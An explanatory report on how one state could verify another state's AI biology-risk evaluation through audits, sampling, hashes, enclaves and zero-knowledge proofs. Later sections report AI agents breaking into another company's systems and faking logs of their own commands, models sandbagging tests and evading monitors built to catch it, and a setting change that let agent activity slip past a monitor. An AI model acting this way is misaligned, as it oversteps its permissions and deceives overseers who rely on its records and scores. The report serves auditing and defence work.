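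*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports on advanced models from spring 2025. All three came out before the standard, so the comparison can serve as a baseline for later reports but cannot show whether developers followed STREAM once it existed. According to the paper, several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies, such as government AI institutes. State A's institute might therefore know much more about a developer's tests than State B could learn from the public report.

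The first version of STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, so State B would need other criteria for cyber tests and human uplift studies. Full disclosure also does not show that a test was good or that the report is accurate. A developer could meet the reporting standard by describing every step of an easy test, or by giving a complete account that was partly false.

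An outside reviewer who reads only a developer's written risk report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether one chapter contradicts another. With an unredacted copy, they can also judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. But to find out whether the reported results are true, the reviewer needs the logs or a chance to repeat some of the tests.

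### How much assurance each kind of access gives

Brundage and colleagues based their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this difference between reading a company's account and checking it. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
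| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and major training runs the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring system, and collusion between several parties |
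| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Even at AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors use the model and run their own tests on it, so a document-only audit of State A's institute would fall below that level. The levels are meant for audits of companies, but the same reasoning applies to a government institute.

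At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests to check whether it ran them as described. State B could do this from abroad if it had remote access to the model. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-2 could become achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were uncertain about both.

Auditors need to be on site only at AAL-4, which includes unannounced inspections and physical checks of hardware. At lower levels, they gain more from access to the model and its logs than from working at the company's offices. An inspector who visits State A's institute but reads only preselected documents gets no more assurance than one who receives the same documents by email.

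Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, or assume the worst, when a company withholds access without adequate justification. This rule would be hard to apply between governments. State A might have a good reason to keep its biology questions off a video link, and State B could not fairly treat that refusal as a sign of a weak test. State B could draw the inference if State A also refused to let anyone read the questions in State A's own building.

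### State B's audit, item by item

Suppose State B wants to check the report that State A's institute wrote about the new model. The table shows what State B's auditors could learn from each method.

| Question | Documents | Live remote access | On-site presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the institute test the model now on sale? | The report gives a version name and settings, but State B has to trust them | Auditors send the same prompts to the tested and released versions and compare the answers | Adds little, unless the institute holds its own copy of the model that auditors can examine |
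| Were the safeguards on or off? | The protocol and logs state the setting | Staff repeat some requests with each setting while auditors watch | Auditors change the settings themselves |
| How hard did testers try to draw out the model's abilities? | Auditors see the prompts, attempts and hours that the institute chose to report | They search for discarded attempts and try their own prompts on a sample of questions | They question testers separately and watch them work, but a better method could still exist |
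| Was the grading sound? | They read the rubric and regrade the answers the institute sends | They choose answers at random and regrade those | Cleared specialists read questions and answers too sensitive to transmit |
| Did the testers omit any runs? | Gaps in the run numbers may offer a clue | Auditors compare the logs with usage records held elsewhere | They ask staff in private and look for other test systems, but a run outside all of them may stay hidden |
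| Was the institute independent? | Contracts, conflict-of-interest forms and drafts may show outside influence | Auditors interview staff by video, without knowing who else is listening | Private interviews are easier, but a phone call from a senior official may leave no record |

An on-site visit helps least with checking the model's identity. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of a model, a pattern in its answers that auditors can compare with answers from the version on sale. State B's team could do that remotely, and would have to repeat it after the launch. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, for example by relaxing a filter or adding a tool.

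Remote access to the model could expose private questions that State B wants to keep for future tests. If State A's staff operate the screen, they see every question the auditors ask. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the audited body can neither watch nor influence the auditors' tests. State A would need to agree to this, and it might object to foreigners running tests it could not see.

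To check the grading, auditors need to trace a headline score back to the individual answers. In August 2026, the OECD added advice to its *Good Laboratory Practice* questions and answers for laboratories that keep raw data in databases. Under that advice, a laboratory should be able to trace each processed figure to the raw data and reconstruct every step between them. If State A's institute kept its records that way, an auditor could trace a score of "60 per cent" to the 60 answers out of 100 that the graders marked correct. Auditors could do most of this work remotely, except where the answers contained dangerous details.

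Electronic test logs, unlike a sterile drug production line, are technically easy to inspect from abroad, but secrecy may still make a visit necessary. A drug company can usually show its production line on video without endangering anyone, while State A may be unwilling or legally unable to send weapons questions over a link that State B's staff could record. Inspectors would then have to visit because the records could not leave the building.

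State B could therefore save its limited visiting time for reading the secret questions and interviewing the testers. It could verify the model's identity and safeguard settings by remote access and regrade the harmless answers at home. Its report should follow PIC/S's advice and list anything the auditors did not see, because a finding of no fault in the grading would mean much less if they had never read the biology answers.

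### How many results to check

Auditors cannot regrade every answer in a large test, so they would regrade a sample. Suppose someone at State A's institute altered 5 per cent of the logged results to make the model look safer. The chance that all 60 results in a random sample are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so the auditors would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered result.

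The required sample grows quickly as alterations become rarer. The figures below assume a very large set of logs.

| Share of results altered | Chance that 60 random checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every altered result in their sample. If they recognise only half, perhaps because the forger replaced the model's correct answers with plausible wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. Asking the model the same question again would not always reveal the change, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

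State B must also choose the sample itself, or State A's institute could leave out the altered results. In a document-only audit, State B can do this only if it first receives a complete list of runs and then names the ones it wants. State A should send those records quickly, because a delay of several days would give someone time to hide problems in them, as the remote drug inspectors feared.

If the testers never logged the altered or embarrassing runs, auditors will not find them in the logs, whether they check 60 results or all 10,000. The allegations about the German laboratory LPT raised the same problem.

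To find missing runs, State B needs a record that the testers do not control. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may keep its own count of requests. If the institute logged 12,000 requests and the developer counted 14,000, the auditors would know to ask about the difference, though it could be innocent, because testers send trial messages and lose connections. However, a developer that wants a reassuring result could adjust its count to match the institute's.

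If the institute runs the model on its own computers, auditors could compare the logs with records of computing use. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, and warn that it is hard to do well and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take such figures on trust. Auditors using this method would also find a large hidden test more easily than ten unrecorded questions. Cryptographic and hardware checks could make logs harder to falsify, but only for runs that pass through the protected system.

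Sampling can miss misconduct even when the logs are complete and accurate. An auditor who reads 60 separate results may not notice a pattern like the one in the Intas records, so State B should also ask for the distribution of all scores. Neither check would detect weak elicitation, because the testers would have accurately recorded the model's poor performance.

### When the model may be hiding its abilities

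Auditors who sit beside State A's testers can make sure that the answers come from the model and that nobody changes them, but they still see only the answers. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 biology questions right. It may know only 40 of the answers, or the testers may have prompted it badly. It may also have recognised the test and given some wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The answers could be identical in all three cases, so an auditor may be unable to tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, whether on site or remote.

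To tell these explanations apart, auditors need to experiment on the model. Brundage and colleagues include investigations of sandbagging at AAL-2, where auditors can study some of the model's internals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Specialists could search these numbers for signs that the model had identified the correct answer before writing a wrong one. They could also disguise the questions as ordinary requests and see whether the score rises.

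The specialists could also train the model briefly on a few of the questions and then test it on the rest. If its score jumped from 40 to 80 after far too little training to teach it the biology, it probably had the knowledge already. If the score stayed at 40, it would seem less likely that the model was hiding ability, but the specialists might have used the wrong training method or too few examples. The result would reduce State B's uncertainty but would not prove that the model had done its best.

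The developer may refuse to let its model's internals leave a secure building, so State B's specialists might have to travel to run these experiments. The trip would be worthwhile only if State A and the developer let them work on the model directly, because watching the ordinary test in person would teach them no more about hidden abilities than watching it by video.

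## How could an auditor check a secret AI test without learning its contents?

State B wants to know whether State A's institute reported its biology score honestly and whether the test behind the score was any good. Cryptography and special hardware can help State B check the reporting without seeing any of the test. Checking the test's quality requires someone State B trusts to read at least some of the questions, and some doubt remains even then.

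In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches to this problem, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the ordinary meaning of those labels, reading records in a guarded room is oversight, a mathematical proof of a test score is proof-based, and a chip that certifies what it ran is infrastructure. The paper also examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, an auditor could check that a model answered fewer than 30 of 100 specific questions correctly, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague to verify. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

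### Reading the test in a guarded room

In a secure-room audit, State B's specialists travel to State A and read the questions, answers and grades there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several routines that other fields already use for this. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and get read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's computers and take no copies away. Visitors to US facilities that hold highly classified intelligence hand in their phones, and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance.

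At State A's institute, a visit could go like this:

1. The two governments agree on named specialists who hold the necessary clearances.
2. The specialists hand in their devices and use the institute's computers, which have no outside connection.
3. They see a complete list of runs, choose some at random, and read the question, answer and grade for each.
4. Their notes stay in the room until an official has checked them for weapons information.
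5. They report in a form both sides have agreed, such as "52 of the 60 questions were hard enough".

This is the most direct way to find out whether State A's questions are good, because a qualified person reads them. It assumes the institute's computers display the real records and the specialists will not reveal what they remember. State A could also censor an embarrassing report by calling it sensitive. For audits of companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the host only a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions.

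The paper is mainly about embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This suggests that State B's auditors could also learn things on site that they would miss by reading a document.

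In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. State B's team could face the same problem if a test produced more logs than a few cleared people could read.

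Both assessments show that a developer can let outsiders examine sensitive systems, though neither involved a foreign government or a weapons-risk test. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government body. State B could adapt this by posting one specialist at State A's institute. Unlike a tester on secondment, the specialist would work for State B and have a duty to report home. During a long posting, however, the specialist might become too friendly with the hosts to criticise them.

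The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has examined the risks of giving outsiders access to frontier AI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including AI company staff. Google supported the project, which covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

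The framework has three levels of access. At the first level, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. At the second, they see some of the model's internals and may be able to retrain it on their own data. At the third, they get the full weights and comprehensive documents. A matrix rates each type of access for risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. State B's auditors would not need that permission to read a finished test, though they might need it to investigate whether the model was hiding an ability.

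Hurel and colleagues rate access to evaluation data and results as high risk for accidental exposure but low risk for "weaponisation", the use of a model's abilities to cause harm. They call their ratings indicative, and the low weaponisation rating should not be applied to State A's biology logs, which could be nearly as dangerous as the model itself.

For security, the RUSI framework recommends environments from which users cannot export data, records of every session, staff vetting, and passwords that expire automatically. It makes the developer responsible for all technical controls. If State A's institute hosted an audit under the same arrangement, it could decide what the auditors saw on their screens, so State B would need a way to check that the records were genuine.

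### Fixing the records before the visit

State A's staff could edit the test records the week before the auditors arrive. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would expose this. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same fingerprint, so the institute can send State B the fingerprint now and show the file later.

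Suppose the institute has records of 10,000 runs. Its software adds a long random number to each record and computes a fingerprint of the result. Without the random number, State B could guess some of the records. For example, if a record contained only a question number and an answer from A to D, State B could fingerprint all four possibilities and see which one matched.

The software then combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one remains, and the institute sends this final fingerprint to State B along with the number of records. State B's auditors choose their sample only after they receive it. If they ask for record 7,312, the institute shows them the record, its random number and the 14 other fingerprints they need to recompute the final fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has changed that record since the institute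 sent the final fingerprint. The auditors should do this calculation on a device they trust, because the institute's computer could display a false match.

The auditors can therefore check 60 records without seeing the other 9,940. As with any random sample, they could still miss rare alterations.

A fingerprint cannot show that a record was accurate when it was made. Charnock and colleagues report that the agents in the OpenAI investigation had learned to fake the record of their own commands, which affected roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. An estimated 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Those transcripts would still have matched their fingerprints, despite the errors and gaps. The institute could reduce the opportunity for tampering by sending a new fingerprint every hour during the test instead of one at the end, but a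 tester could still run the model outside the recording system.

Programmers already use linked fingerprints to track changes to software, so the method is mature. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among its verification mechanisms. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of China's Tsinghua University, also calls for tamper-evident records of which model someone ran and what it did. No government appears to have used such records to audit another government's AI test.

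### Sending questions for the host to run

State B can write its own questions instead of reading State A's secret ones. Its biologists might prepare 50 questions about the same skills, using only unclassified, published science. State B sends State A a fingerprint of the set in advance, so it can show later that it did not change the questions after seeing the result. It hands over the questions on the day of the test, so nobody has time to train the model on them. State A's testers run them with the same model, settings and prompting methods they used for their own test, and both sides grade the answers.

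State B knows how hard its own questions are, so it can interpret a score on them better than a score on questions it has never seen. If the model does badly on State A's test but well on State B's, the auditors have a good reason to ask why. Small differences would mean little, because a score of 40 per cent on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

State B still has to trust that the testers used the right model and tried as hard as they had before. State A could also learn from the questions what State B considers dangerous. Questions lose their value once a developer has seen them, so State B should use each set only once. This becomes expensive if specialists have to write a new set for every model.

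Private evaluators already test unreleased models with their own questions, but they usually run the tests themselves over a remote connection. Charnock and colleagues mention a variant in which evaluators give developers tests to run on unfinished versions of a model, and see this as an early step towards direct inspection of how companies train models.

### How a warhead inspector gets a yes or no

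Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle a warhead. They need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes their work as the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons.

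Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain may not help Norway acquire a nuclear weapon. A UK government working paper on the project (2010) explained that the host therefore has to manage access to its sites carefully, and that the inspectors must also avoid learning sensitive information. This is stricter than ordinary confidentiality, since even trustworthy Norwegian inspectors should not see the secret.

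The two countries' solution was an information barrier, a device that sits between the radiation detector and the inspector. Suppose the two sides have agreed to check whether a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The detector measures radiation through the container's wall. A simple computer inside the barrier compares the measurement with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

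The host fears that the device secretly stores the measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time. Britain and Norway therefore designed the hardware and software together. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* requires both sides to approve any equipment and confirm that it can perform only the agreed tasks and cannot acquire sensitive information.

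The two sides could build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The host would keep the one that had measured the warhead, in case it still held data. The inspectors could also test the device on harmless objects that should produce a red light.

Norway and the UK tested their procedures in exercises with a mock weapon. Norway first played a nuclear-armed host, while British participants played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. They later swapped roles. The UK government says officials from twelve states without nuclear weapons attended a workshop about the project in 2011.

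A separate British–American exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily the two sides can lose confidence in the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the host and the inspectors had different expectations. The inspectors had not expected to have to justify certain checks on whether equipment was genuine, and friction soon followed. State A and State B could avoid that argument by agreeing on the list of checks before the visit.

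An information barrier for AI would keep the questions and answers inside a sealed computer and release only a score, or whether the score was below an agreed limit. But State B would not know what a low score meant unless it already trusted the questions. In warhead inspection, a green light is useful because both sides understand what the device is measuring.

### Making the computer vouch for the test

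Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract, which is called hardware attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests in an enclave when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. In State A's case it would work as follows:

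1. The enclave starts a program whose code State B has already examined, and the chip signs its fingerprint.
2. The developer and the institute check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the institute sends in the encrypted questions and grading program.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading program to that result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

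The developer never sees the questions, the institute never sees the weights, and State B sees neither. State B could still read the grading program if State A agreed, because only the questions have to stay secret. The system can also check later that a user's answer came from the tested model. State B could use this to find out whether that model is the one now on sale, provided the developer also served its customers from enclaves.

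The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's cloud computers. It used three standard tests with 500 prompts each, including one with multiple-choice exam questions and one that checks for toxic answers. The enclave could not use the graphics chips that normally run AI models, so the testing was slow and expensive for such a small model.

| | Enclave | Same kind of processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
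|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on the exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these rates, a test that produced a million tokens would cost $58 and take about six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the graphics chip. A government could easily afford $58, but the most advanced models are far too large for this setup. The lower exam score is also a concern. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and a compressed model could look less dangerous than the version customers use.

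Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of an ordinary run. But when they wrote their paper, a protected test could not run across several such chips, which a large model would require.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer or, in the prototype, Amazon. That would be a serious obstacle if State A were China and the chips were American, or the other way round. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would let each government rely on the one it trusted, but it would also create more copies of the questions, and a flaw in any one kind of chip could leak them. Researchers have already found ways to attack some enclaves, and State A's institute would have the machine in its own building.

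More ambitious designs would build verification into data centre hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would let only the final result of a test leave the machine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify some international AI agreements with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment in new infrastructure.

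### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would let State B check a score without trusting a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this idea to test scores, using zero-knowledge proofs called zkSNARKs that are short and quick to check.

The developer first publishes h, the fingerprint of the model's weights. It then runs the model on a set of questions D and gets a score s. A special program translates every step of that calculation into equations and produces a proof of this statement:

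*I know weights w whose fingerprint is h, and a model with those weights scores s on the questions D.*

State B can check the proof on its own computer without learning w. The published method keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's general design. In principle, the questions can also stay hidden behind a fingerprint. But whoever produces the proof normally needs both the weights and the questions, so without an enclave, either the developer would have to show its model to State A's institute or the institute would have to show its questions to the developer.

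The proof rules out an invented score, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, says the extra time and computing are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond what is commercially viable for the most advanced models. If the overhead were 1,000 times, a test that normally used $1,000 of computing would cost $1 million. The survey classes the technique as still needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined offered it as a product.

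*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a system that supplies a proof with each answer from a large language model. The proof stays the same size however large the model is, which makes it easy to send and check. However, even a short proof can take a very long time to produce.

Commercial viability may also be too strict a standard for an audit. A company cannot make customers wait hours for each answer, but State A's institute could prove a random sample of 20 answers over several weeks. State B would have to choose the sample after the institute committed to all its answers. This might make the method practical sooner, though not in time for a decision due on launch day.

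### Auditing State A's biology test

State B could combine several of these methods now, without better chips or proofs that take less computation. Suppose the two governments have a security agreement and State A's institute is about to test the new model.

| Stage | What the two states do | What State B learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The institute sends fingerprints of its questions, grading rules and planned settings, and the developer sends one of the model | Nobody can later swap in easier questions or a weaker model without State B being able to find out |
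| During the test | Recording software sends a new fingerprint of the logs every hour | Staff have little time to edit a record unnoticed |
| Last day of the test | Testers run 50 questions from State B | Whether the model also does badly on questions State B trusts |
| The following week | Three cleared specialists from State B read 60 random runs in the institute's secure room and check their fingerprints | Whether those records are intact, the questions are hard and the grading is fair |
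| On release | The developer confirms the fingerprint of the version on sale, and State B compares some of that version's answers with the earlier ones | Whether customers are getting the tested model |

The developer's confirmation in the last row is only a promise unless the model runs in an enclave or its weights are public. If the weights are public, State B can compute their fingerprint itself.

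The specialists could briefly report that the records matched their fingerprints, 52 of the 60 questions were hard enough, and the graders marked three answers too strictly. State B's other officials would not learn the questions' contents. They would have to trust their own specialists, which is probably easier than trusting State A's.

If State A refused to admit anyone, State B could still use the fingerprints, its own 50 questions and, for a small enough model, hardware attestation. State B could then be reasonably confident that the institute had reported the score correctly, but would know much less about the test that produced it.

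### Were the questions good?

Fingerprints, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs don't show whether a test is good. All three could still confirm the score if State A asked 100 school-level biology questions, or 100 questions that no model could answer.

State B could learn something about the questions without reading them by asking State A to run the same test on two reference models, a public one known to be weak in biology and another known to be strong. If the strong model scored 70 per cent and the weak one 20, the test could at least distinguish between them. If both scored 20, the questions might be too hard, badly worded or unfairly graded. This resembles checking a warhead detector on objects whose contents the inspectors already know. But even a test that distinguishes between the two models may not measure any knowledge that would help build a weapon.

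The specialists in the secure room can judge whether the questions they read are relevant, but they may not notice what the test leaves out. State A's biologists might have written excellent questions about growing a pathogen and none about spreading it, and a sample of those questions would look fine. State B should therefore also ask for a list of the steps towards a weapon that the test is meant to cover, with the number of questions on each. State A may consider that list even more sensitive than the questions.

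### Did the testers try hard enough?

A single dangerous answer can prove that a model is able to help with a weapon. However many attempts fail, the model may still have that ability, because the testers may have given up too early or overlooked a prompt that would have worked.

Besides reviewing the testers' records and trying other prompts, State B could test the testers. It could train a public model to hide some harmless skill, such as answering questions about an invented language, and ask State A's institute to find out what the model can do. If the testers discovered the skill, State B would have some evidence that they were competent and persistent. But they might try harder on a challenge from a foreign government than on a routine test, and a more advanced model might hide its abilities better.

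The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI already requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming, according to Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Complying may be difficult. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected even by monitors designed to catch it. An auditor therefore could not treat the absence of a warning from such a monitor as proof that a model had not underperformed on purpose, although the finding does not show that Astra does this without being told to.

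Earlier versions of a model may reveal more than the final one. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. They warn that a model may stop showing such signs by the time training ends. State B's auditors could therefore ask State A's institute to test several versions saved during training. If the biology score rose steadily and then dropped just before release, the developer might have removed dangerous knowledge, or the model might have learned to hide it. The auditors would have to ask the developer what changed between the versions before and after the drop, and then test its explanation on both.
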